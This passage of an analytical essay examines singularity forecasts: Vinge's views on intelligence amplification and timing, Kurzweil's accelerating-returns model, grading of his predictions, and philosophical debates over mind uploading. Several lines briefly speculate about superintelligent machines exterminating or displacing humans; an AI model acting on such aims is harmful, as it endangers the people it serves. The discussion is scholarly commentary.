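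Counting better access to information as higher intelligence is also a problem, because a public library would then qualify, and libraries have existed for thousands of years without causing runaway growth in intelligence. Damien Sullivan extended this argument in the 1998 debate. He wrote that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, so companies already do superhuman work, and by that standard the singularity had already happened, through language, money, writing and law. This is a fair use of "superhuman", but nobody inside the company has become more intelligent. Vinge's argument requires amplification to change how people think, and his examples of easy progress don't show that it would.

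Vinge acknowledged that adding a fast connection to the brain would be "vastly more intractable" than using its existing pathways, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might develop around the connection. The finished human design, which was supposed to make amplification easy, also makes it difficult to connect anything new. By 2026, pure AI had advanced much further than brain implants, so his view that amplification would be easier looks wrong so far.

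### An enhanced elite with old instincts

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be a safe way to reach the singularity, since people would take part in it themselves, but he concluded that it might not be. One of his informal reviewers had told him that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Whoever was amplified first would have an advantage over everyone else, including in getting the next improvement. Vinge saw a similar problem even in software for meetings. A system that helps a project team focus would, in politics, enforce the power of the people who wrote its rules.

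Vinge also shared a worry raised by his friend Gannis that amplified people would keep their inherited aggression and have far more power to act on it, while a newly designed mind might be more benign. He repeated the point in 2010, saying abrupt amplification would not be especially safe because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", though gradual amplification might be better.

This seems right about the people, but he had little basis for the comparison with machines. A designed mind inherits neither a taste for fighting nor affection. Elsewhere in the paper he treated human extinction as a real possibility if superhuman machines arrived. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable, so competitors would build the dangerous version. He thought governments could not stop any of this, because a law against it would only ensure that somebody else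 got there first.

### What becomes of the amplified self

Vinge then asked what people should want in the best case. He answered that humans would become their own successors, treat unaltered people kindly, and live for as long as they could make the universe last.

Vinge argued that a mind that stayed the same size could not live forever, because within a few thousand years it would be like "a repeating tape loop". To go on living it would have to grow. It would still be everything the original was, and vastly more, but he asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once it was great enough, with the soul it had originally been. Five years later he said that he could imagine living for ten thousand years, but that to live for a million or a billion he would have to become something much greater. He did not object to this, but he said the goal was "not quite what it might have seemed".

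He also doubted that a growing mind would remain one continuous self. Each person now has a private mind and exchanges thoughts with others slowly, through speech and writing. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at many speeds, some far faster than speech. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. If two minds shared their contents as fast as the parts of a single brain do, there would be no obvious boundary between them. Vinge thought that ordinary ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds, and that a later ethics might distinguish self from other by the speed of the connection.

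In a 1996 essay attached to his replies, Vinge tried to make this less frightening. Bacteria compete, but they also pass genes across a wide range of types, so the losers often contribute to later solutions. Similarly, when a company fails, its staff usually take what they know elsewhere. He imagined a network with billions of nodes, in which competition would be a kind of sharing and knowledge need never be lost. A very large mind might form there to work on a hard problem and later split into "smaller souls", perhaps of human size.

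Whether merging with a superintelligence is a comforting prospect depends on what you want to preserve. When a rival takes over a company, the patents and most of the staff may remain, but the company no longer exists. A person who merged in the same way would leave behind memories and skills, and philosophers disagree about whether that counts as surviving. Vinge acknowledged that such a world undermines "the notion of persistent self", which most people consider fundamental to their existence.

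### The dates, and how to tell if he was wrong

The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, giving specific years so that nobody could accuse him of moving the date.

He based these dates largely on hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, the first gap would close in about 20 years and the second in about 66, in the late 2050s. Vinge accepted that if the second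 estimate was right, the singularity might never happen.

Vinge's lower limit was right, since the singularity did not happen before 2005. The thirty years in his abstract ended in March 2023 without superhuman intelligence. He still stood by the wider window, which runs through 2030, in 2010, and he died in 2024. As of October 2026, the window has a little over four years left.

Vinge later defined the threshold as surpassing people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no system yet does. Klainerman grants that AI has produced remarkable mathematics, including OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but argues that this doesn't show that AI can invent new theories or keep improving itself without people. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, people will still make the major improvements to AI that need new ideas. These achievements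 don't amount to what Vinge predicted, though he may yet turn out to be right, and 2030 looks less far-fetched now than it did in 2010.

Missing the date would not refute the idea. Hanson complained in 1998 that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come once superhumans existed, and that Vinge's dramatic views on timing were separate opinions he wouldn't defend.

Unusually for a forecaster, Vinge described what would show that his prediction was failing. If there was to be no singularity, he wrote in 1993, hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. The clock speeds of ordinary processors did stop rising quickly around 2004, but the main cause was heat, and manufacturers kept total performance growing by putting many processors on a chip. By 2010, Vinge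 could say that hardware was still on track.

Vinge came to think that software was the more likely obstacle. In 1998 he proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same amount to what software could do. He offered this as something people might say in 2050 to explain why the singularity had not happened, without claiming it was true. If it were true and hardware kept improving exponentially, software would still improve at a steady rate, but without a runaway.

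Vinge suggested watching how programmers worked. If they went on designing large systems step by step, he would bet on failure. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods for very powerful machines, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. This was a good forecast, because from about 2012 neural networks, which engineers train rather than write line by line, took over much of AI. By Vinge's own test, that counts in favour of the singularity. But the test only detects a change in how people build software, and that change could happen without runaway machine intelligence following it.

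### The Age of Failed Dreams

In the same year, Vinge ranked the possible futures by likelihood. He thought the most likely was a very fast takeoff from networks of small computers, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people never learned to manage complex software. Vinge (2007) devoted a talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, to the second case. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but said a good planner should consider the alternatives.

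Vinge called this future the Age of Failed Dreams. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Since nobody can make good use of better computers, demand for them falls, and manufacturers slow development even though physics would allow further progress. Materials research then stagnates, partly for lack of new computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving the longest, so people have superb entertainment and enormous databases that they can't properly use. In 2040, elderly enthusiasts wander around their care homes asking where the singularity is. By 2026 the scenario's central premise had failed, because AI developers had found uses for far more computing power than manufacturers had expected to sell them.

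Vinge saw three long-term possibilities if the singularity did not happen. The first was a return to the Cold War's nuclear standoff, made worse by environmental stress, which he thought could very plausibly destroy civilisation. The second was a golden age, in which population declines peacefully, everyone becomes prosperous, and people have thousands of years to catch up on the discoveries they had been too busy to make. The third, which he called the Wheel of Time, was a cycle of disasters and recoveries. He found it much more plausible than the golden age. Above all, he recommended establishing self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would require cutting the cost of reaching orbit by at least a factor of ten.

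He did not consider the singularity the safe alternative. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, he thought superintelligent machines would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup, since people can function without massive connectivity. When someone asked how long the dangerous period would last, when the machines were clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them, he said "about four hours."

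## Kurzweil's accelerating curve and its critics, 1999–2026

Vinge thought nobody could see past the singularity, and he estimated its date from rough guesses about hardware. Ray Kurzweil, who was already known for his reading machines and speech-recognition software, thought he could predict the date more accurately and describe what would follow. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he published well over a hundred dated forecasts, and two years later he set out the mathematics behind them. His best-known forecasts are human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

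### Better tools and the next technology

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues from two feedback loops. People use each generation of tools to make the next, so better tools speed up progress. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil concludes that the power of a technology grows exponentially, and that the rate of growth itself rises.

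Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off once engineers exhaust the method, but he says growth continues because they switch to another. Computing moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. In *celebrating*, a collection for the anniversary of his 2005 book, Kurzweil (2020) says a replacement tends to be ready because research money moves to possible successors as the old technology nears its limit, and one of them usually has a niche market already. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes without losing the vacuum, transistors were already selling in portable radios.

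Kurzweil thinks most people miss the acceleration because an exponential curve looks like a straight line over a short period. The public hardly noticed when the internet quadrupled from 20,000 to 80,000 computers in two years during the 1980s, but did notice a decade later when it quadrupled again, from 20 million to 80 million.

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He reckons that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Steady doubling would give about 15,000 years, but he gets a higher figure because he thinks the acceleration is itself growing. The arithmetic is reasonable, but nobody has a unit for progress. You can count the transistors on a chip, but it is hard to say whether the web was a bigger advance than the printing press, let alone by what factor.

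### What a thousand dollars buys

Computing does have a unit. Kurzweil plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 machines spanning the twentieth century. The scale he used turns exponential growth into a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. He fitted this formula:

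calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

To predict when computers would match the brain's processing capacity, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023. He argued that even a large error in the brain estimate would move the date by only a few years. His formula roughly supports this, since needing a thousand times more computing power would delay the date by less than nine years.

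The forecast for 2023 was too optimistic, though by less than one might expect after more than two decades. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in late 2022, cost $1,599, or a little over $900 in 2000 dollars. It does about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second at ordinary precision, and about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ on the looser measure that Nvidia advertises for AI. It therefore falls short of Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain by a factor of 15 to 250.

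The miss damages the double exponential more than the exponential, because growth continued at roughly its old rate instead of accelerating. From his figure for 2000 to that card, computing per dollar doubled between 15 and 19 times, or once every 14 to 18 months. His formula required about 22 doublings, each faster than the last.

### Very fast, but finite at every date

Kurzweil's mathematical model has two parts. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and computers help people add to that knowledge. If total computing is proportional to W, then dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, which gives

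dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W

Dividing by W shows that the percentage growth rate, k·e^(gt), rises exponentially. W is then a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent is itself an exponential. (The last line of his own derivation contains a slip. It puts one power of t on top of another in a way that multiplies out to t squared, which grows more slowly. The formula he fitted to the 49 machines is a true double exponential.)

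The extra acceleration therefore comes from spending, which the model assumes will grow exponentially forever. But spending on computers can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, the acceleration depends on how fast the economy can grow.

Ord notes that Kurzweil also proposed a version in which the feedback produces the double exponential without any outside help. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he suggested that

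dA/dt = kA ln A

where A is capability. One way to get this is to let A be the number of AI researchers and suppose that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number, because researchers gain a little from one another's work. To solve it, divide both sides by A. The left side becomes the growth rate of ln A, so

d(ln A)/dt = k ln A

This means ln A grows exponentially. If A starts at A₀, then ln A = e^(kt) ln A₀, so A = A₀^(e^(kt)). A stays finite however large t becomes.

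In this table, all three quantities start at 10 and reach 100 after ten years.

| Years | Growth rate proportional to A | Proportional to A ln A | Proportional to A² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | infinite after 11.1 years |
| 30 | 10,000 | 100 million | |
| 50 | 1 million | 10³² | |

The exponential gains one zero every decade, while the number of zeros in the next column doubles. A² is the feedback in von Foerster's population equation, and it makes growth reach infinity at a finite date, very soon after the start. The A ln A law can't hold at very small values of A, since a lone researcher, for whom ln A is zero, would make no progress.

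Kurzweil preferred this law partly because it avoids a literal singularity. As quoted by Ord, he found it hard to see how people could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". So the singularity's best-known advocate doesn't believe in one in the mathematical sense. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he was comparing the future to the event horizon of a black hole. Densities there are finite, but it is difficult to see past the horizon from outside. He wrote "difficult rather than impossible" because of Hawking radiation, the faint radiation that physicists expect black holes to give off. He had already argued in the earlier essay that people can say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

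Having given up the literal singularity, Kurzweil needs another way to date the event. In 2001 he had called it the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", but neither an exponential nor a double exponential has such a phase. How steep the curve looks depends on the scale of the graph: the years just before 2000 look steep on a graph that ends in 2000 but flat on one that ends in 2100. The function 1/(T − t) becomes infinite at a particular date, T, but Kurzweil's law gives no such date, so he has to choose a level of capability and call the year it arrives the singularity.

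### The milestones and the S-curve

Kurzweil uses a longer history to argue that acceleration is general. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major steps of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands. Around the year 1000, a major change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 it took a few years. Fisher and Severini point out that he eventually extended the law back to the Big Bang, treating the history of the universe as a growth of order. That claim goes well beyond what data on 49 calculators can support, and it is one reason critics call the theory religious.

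They also found a forerunner in the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction and later extended it to thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner.

People who choose milestones know more about recent events and care about them more, so their lists will tend to contain several from the past century, a few from the past thousand years, and very few from any particular million years before that. The gaps between milestones then shrink towards the present even if change is not accelerating. A scholar making such a list in 1500 would probably have found progress converging on 1500. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil answered by plotting fifteen lists from different people and institutions, which all showed the same pattern. This addresses the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but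 it does not rule out a bias towards recent events that all the compilers share.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had assembled many of these lists, drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to thirteen sets of milestones and preferred the S-curve. He argued that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline.

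Early data can hardly settle this. The standard S-curve is the logistic, which adds one term to the exponential equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. When A is 1 per cent of K, growth is only 1 per cent slower than it would be with no ceiling. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and double every year at first.

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 billion | Ceiling of 1 million |
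| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 32,767 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1.05 million | 512,000 |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 32.5 million | 971,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 518 million | 999,000 |

After 15 years, the quantity that will soon stall is only 3 per cent below the one that will grow forever, a gap much smaller than the scatter among Kurzweil's 49 machines. Even when the stalling quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its doubling time has lengthened only from 12 months to about 13, though little more than three doublings remain. A century of exponential growth is therefore almost no evidence about whether a ceiling lies just ahead. Modis's dates are similarly poor evidence, because small changes in them could move the ceiling a long way.

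Kurzweil replies that his critics are describing a single technology rather than the succession of technologies he has in mind. He agrees that rabbits in Australia run out of food, but thinks technology draws on "relatively unbounded" resources, namely its own growing stock of tools and an endless variety of new problems and ideas. He says computing has physical limits, but that they will not matter this century.

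Computing supports Kurzweil's case because it kept improving through several changes of method, but he chose it as an example because it kept growing. Airliners also moved from piston engines to jets, and passengers crossed the Atlantic much faster in 1960 than in 1940, but they cross it no faster today. Concorde was faster, but it cost too much to run, and the airlines retired it in 2003. A new S-curve begins only if a better method exists and people can afford it. Kurzweil gives good reasons to think people will look for such a method, but those reasons don't show that they will find one.

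In *Appendix L*, Bess objects that exponential growth is unsustainable in practice. He extends Kurzweil's illustration that the world would repeat the twentieth century's progress in 14 years, then again in 7. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's law doesn't imply this absurd result. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. The second interval is about half the first, but later ones shrink more slowly and their total grows without limit, so progress doesn't become infinite by any finite date.

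### Cheaper hardware and better minds

Kurzweil himself calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI. In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against him that software would be the obstacle. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument. To produce the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

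Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that scientists find more variation the more closely they look at the brain, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. Copying a brain doesn't avoid the problem, because a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave, and the copyist has to know both. They added, in extracts reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, that scientific advances are "often irregular, with unpredictable flashes of insight". A laboratory therefore can't schedule a discovery about memory the way a chip company can plan for a denser chip in two years.

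AI Impacts replies that these claims are too qualitative to support a date. Even if progress is slow and much work remains, the work could still be finished by 2045. Predicting whether it will be requires some measure of both the rate of progress and the amount of work left.

Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen did not appear to have read the 2005 book whose title he was parodying. He also argued that the genome contains far less information than a finished brain, so the brain's design must contain much repetition. This is a good answer to the idea that researchers must describe every circuit separately. But a short set of instructions can still be hard to understand, just as people have studied the consequences of chess's rules for centuries even though the rules fit on a page.

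AI developers got much further without understanding the brain than Allen and Greaves expected. They trained large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text, and the networks learned to converse, write programs and solve hard mathematical problems. This is strong evidence against the claim that such software first requires a deep science of cognition, and weaker evidence against Kurzweil's 2001 view that reverse-engineering the brain was the most compelling route. Kurzweil also mentioned training neural networks to read as another route. In one of his best forecasts, he expected that during the 2010s computers would be able to read on their own and could then work through the world's literature.

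Kurzweil's arithmetic still leaves a gap between hardware and intelligence. He imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's and think a million times faster, and says they would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the century. The extra intelligence is not used in the calculation, presumably because nobody knows how to convert it into years. And the speed would produce a century of progress only if science required nothing but thinking. Science also requires experiments, and one on ageing in mice would seem to these scientists to last millions of years.

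### Marking the forecasts

Kurzweil's defenders often point to his record. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil reviewed the 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book. Luu's *futurist predictions* quotes the usual summary, by Kurzweil's associate Peter Diamandis, which counts 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, or 86 per cent in total. But IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count of 108 predictions, with 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent.

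The totals differ because graders have to decide how to divide a paragraph about the future into predictions. If a forecast has four independent parts, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, a grader who scores them separately will award 80 per cent on average, while one who requires all four to be right will pass the forecast only 41 per cent of the time. A commenter on the independent grading *assessing kurzweil the results* argued that Kurzweil's grammar is also ambiguous, since "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 computers would disappear and that glasses and contact lenses would project displays directly onto people's retinas. He was partly right if a laboratory prototype is enough, but wrong if he meant something people would ordinarily use.

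Outsiders have been much less generous. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong. One was that faster computers would bring continued economic expansion, with falling prices in nearly every sector, but 2009 fell in the deepest recession since the 1930s.

The forecasts for 2019 received a more systematic test. Thirty-four volunteers marked up to 105 statements each on a five-point scale, and 24 of them marked the whole set. Between them they made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results:

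| Verdict | Share of predictions |
| --- | --- |
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

About a quarter of the forecasts were at least weakly true and two-thirds at least weakly false, considerably worse than his results for 2009. Many of the failures concerned virtual reality. He had predicted phone calls with three-dimensional images convincing enough that the caller would seem to be in the room, and a widely available artificial sense of touch that was "fully convincing". These are partly one mistake counted several times, so 52 per cent somewhat overstates how many separate things he got wrong. Still, he had presented the forecasts as consequences of a law, which was a fairly good guide to the price of computing but a poor one to what people would be able to buy and want to use.

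### 2029 and 2045

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 as an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do". When he first gave that date, most people in the field thought it was far too early. It is now close to the middle of the range of forecasts, although they measure different things.

In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the first "weakly general" AI in August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a fairly easy Turing test (whether it can pass for a human in conversation), resolve ambiguous sentences, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. About 1,900 forecasters gave October 2032 for a harder standard, which includes a two-hour Turing test with expert judges and assembling a model car. The harder standard is closer to Kurzweil's description, but still far short of everything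 any human can do.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (a generalist with a strong forecasting record) said 2047. These dates are for an AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation. They assume that such an AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely, so the expert forecast implies very roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

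None of these forecasts is about 2045, when Kurzweil expects people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. His 2001 formula may explain that number. It implies that $1,000 in 2045 would buy the computing power of 120 million brains, so a billion brains' worth would cost each person about $8,000. This would make people a billion times more intelligent only if intelligence were proportional to calculations per second, and Kurzweil's own remarks about software give good reason to doubt that.

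The 16-year gap between Kurzweil's two dates, 2029 and 2045, is also hard to explain. In 2001 he wrote that a computer that reached the human level would "necessarily soar past it", because it could think faster than people and share whatever it learned. If so, such machines should soon speed up research on their successors, and the singularity should come much less than 16 years after 2029. Yet his hardware curve continues smoothly through 2029, following a trend he fitted to a century of research done by people.

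## What merging would do to a scientist

Kurzweil expects people to spend much of the time between 2029 and 2045 connecting their brains to computers. If that worked, scientists could keep up with superintelligent machines by becoming part of them. The proposed methods of merging differ in how much of the original brain they keep, which affects what a scientist would gain and whether she would still exist to benefit from it.

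### From open skulls to ultrasound

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined an operation on a patient who stays awake throughout, since the brain itself feels no pain. A robot surgeon opens the skull, places a hand covered in microscopic sensors on the brain, and works inwards:

1. The sensors measure the structure and activity of the outermost layer of cells.
2. A computer simulates that layer and compares the simulation with the real cells, correcting it until the two give the same signals.
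3. The patient presses a button that lets the simulation briefly take over from the layer. If she notices a difference, the surgeon adjusts the simulation and she tries again.
4. When she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the layer, which no longer has any effect on her.
5. The surgeon starts on the layer below.

At the end, the skull is empty and a computer runs the whole mind. According to Moravec, the patient has not lost her train of thought. The surgeon disconnects her old body, which dies, and gives her an artificial one.

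Moravec thought that a mind in this form could run faster on faster computers, keep backup copies and exchange memories with other minds. A scientist who ran a thousand times faster than normal would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, though she would still have to wait for her experiments.

Kurzweil would leave the brain in place and add to it. He predicts that in the 2030s, robots the size of blood cells will travel through the capillaries to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought. They will pick up signals from neurons and send them by radio to remote computers, which will simulate extra layers of cortex and send back the results. In a 2014 talk, he imagined seeing somebody important approach and having three seconds to think of something clever to say. He would use a billion extra modules of cortex to come up with it. A mathematician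 stuck on a proof could presumably do the same.

Kurzweil said in interviews about his 2024 book that this would expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045, a thousandth of the increase he had earlier predicted for that year. Nobody has built such a robot. It would need power and a radio link, and it would have to avoid blocking vessels barely wide enough for a blood cell.

Elon Musk's route to merging with machines starts with surgery that people can already have. He co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, arguing that people with phones are already partly merged with computers but are held back by how slowly they type with their thumbs. A surgeon removes a coin-sized piece of skull, and a robot threads 1,024 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. A chip sends the signals from the electrodes to a computer, which learns to recognize the movement the person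 intends. Musk hopes that later devices will let people keep pace with AI.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar argument in "The Merge", a 2017 blog post. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes his warning that humans could end up as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Altman thought the alternative was to merge with AI, which might begin with people becoming close friends with a chatbot. He told the New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded. In January 2026 he and several co-founders launched Merge Labs with about $250 million, some of it from OpenAI. The company hopes to reach neurons with specially designed molecules and ultrasound, without putting electrodes into the brain. It began as a research programme and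 had no product.

Long life appeals to many proponents. Torres writes that uploaded minds would never age "because software is immortal", but old programs stop working unless somebody keeps adapting them to new machines, so an uploaded scientist would depend on whoever maintained her software. Long careers may also be bad for science. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a star life scientist died unexpectedly early, outsiders published markedly more in the field, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

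Shared thought would also make it very hard for scientists to check each other's work independently. Torres expects the boundaries between uploaded people to become porous, which would make collaboration very easy. But two referees with the same memories also have the same blind spots, so the second would add little to the first one's review.

Torres also asks who would own the computers. Even if a scientist could afford the service, the company hosting part of her thinking could raise the price or look at her unpublished ideas. Klainerman already worries that ideas mathematicians type into a chatbot may end up in its answers to other people, and he wants universities to run a consortium that guarantees confidentiality.

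### Whether she survives

Chalmers distinguishes three kinds of uploading in his 2010 paper. In destructive uploading, technicians preserve a brain, slice it thinly, scan the slices and build a simulation from the scans. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to neurons, learn to imitate them and replace them a few at a time, as in a finer version of Moravec's surgery. In non-destructive uploading, a scanner records the brain in enough detail to simulate it without damaging it, so the original person survives.

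One worry is that nobody would be conscious inside the simulation. Pressing Moravec's button wouldn't settle this, because if the simulation copies everything the neurons do, it also copies the process that makes the patient say she feels no different. She would say so whether or not the simulation was conscious.

Chalmers replies that experience is unlikely to fade during gradual replacement. Suppose it did, and halfway through, a patient who used to see bright red saw only dull pink. Her brain would still work exactly as before, so she would sincerely insist that she saw bright red. She would be completely rational yet wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. Some people who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see, so the error isn't impossible, but their brains are damaged, and the argument concerns someone whose thinking works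 perfectly. The argument makes it plausible that an upload would be conscious but doesn't prove it.

The other worry is that the upload would be conscious but would be somebody else. Here Chalmers considers a man called Dave, whose surgeons replace 1 per cent of his brain each month with circuits that do the same job. The case for survival is short:

1. Each month, the person after the operation is the same person as the one before it.
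2. If that holds every month, the person after 100 months is the person who started.
3. So Dave survives, although none of his original brain remains.

Arguments with this structure can go wrong. On a paint chart that runs from red to yellow, you may be unable to tell any patch from its neighbour, but the first and last are obviously different colours. A defender of uploading can reply that the paint drifts a little at every step, whereas Dave's memories, character and abilities stay the same and only the material changes. The argument therefore works if a person depends on what the brain does, and fails if being made of living cells is part of being Dave.

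The duplicate objection starts from non-destructive uploading. A scanner copies Dave's brain, and a digital Dave wakes up in a computer with all his memories while the original Dave is still sitting in the chair. Few people would say that the man in the chair is now the one in the computer, and if a doctor offered to kill him painlessly, he would have good reason to refuse. Destructive uploading produces the same digital Dave but also kills the original. If the copy isn't Dave when the original lives, it is hard to see how killing the original could turn it into him.

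Even gradual uploading, which seems to leave only one Dave, could produce a second candidate. A surgeon could keep all the pieces of brain she removed and reassemble them, as in Thomas Hobbes's version of the ship of Theseus, where somebody collects the old planks and rebuilds the ship. The man with the original brain would have a strong claim to be Dave.

The philosopher Derek Parfit instead argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is whether someone in the future has your memories, intentions and character, connected to yours in the right way, and not whether that person is you. Two people could meet this condition even though neither could strictly be you. On his view, Dave loses little by destructive uploading. Chalmers is less sure, and thinks gradual uploading while awake is the safest method. That seems sensible, since gradual uploading preserves everything that most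 theories say matters except the biological material.

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider criticizes the idea behind most of these proposals, that a person is a pattern of information, like a program that can move from one computer to another. Moravec called this the pattern-identity view. Schneider objects that a person, unlike a pattern, can't exist in many places at once. She also argues that the view gives people a reason not to merge. A scientist who becomes a million times more intelligent hasn't kept her pattern, so if only the pattern makes her who she is, she may not have survived the enhancement.

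A defender can answer that people already survive large changes. A 50-year-old professor has very little in common with the five-year-old she once was, and we still call them the same person because each stage led to the next. This is a good reply to worries about modest enhancement, but it is less reassuring about a millionfold increase, particularly an abrupt one. Proponents would also need a rule for how much change a person can survive at a time, which they have not supplied. Vinge, who expected the amplified self to outgrow the original, thought the ordinary idea of a person would stop applying.

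Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that uploading is a bad bet even if it probably works. A person who uploads dies if the process doesn't preserve her mind. She gains a great deal if it works, but by then medicine will have improved so much that people who keep their brains will also live long and good lives, so the extra benefit doesn't justify the risk of death. Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that people often reasonably accept some risk of death, for example when they drive, so the mere possibility of death can't rule out uploading.

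Levy is right about that, and whether the wager is worth making also depends heavily on who makes it. A healthy woman of 30 who uploads at a 10 per cent risk of death has a 10 per cent chance of losing everything she has. The same gamble looks much better for someone with a month to live. Altman has made the second kind of bet. Torres reports that Altman signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies.

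All this matters more to the scientist herself than to science. If a digital copy of her could do her research equally well, her colleagues would lose nothing professionally, even if she had died in the process.

### A terabyte at ten bits a second

Suppose the scientist does survive the merger and wants to know what is in a terabyte of data, which is 8 trillion bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. How long she needs depends on which rate of taking in information applies.

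| Rate | What moves at this rate | Time for a terabyte |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 bits a second | Human behaviour (estimate) | About 25,000 years |
| 1 million bits a second | A slow internet connection | About 93 days |
| 1 billion bits a second | Signals entering the human senses (estimate) | About 2.2 hours |

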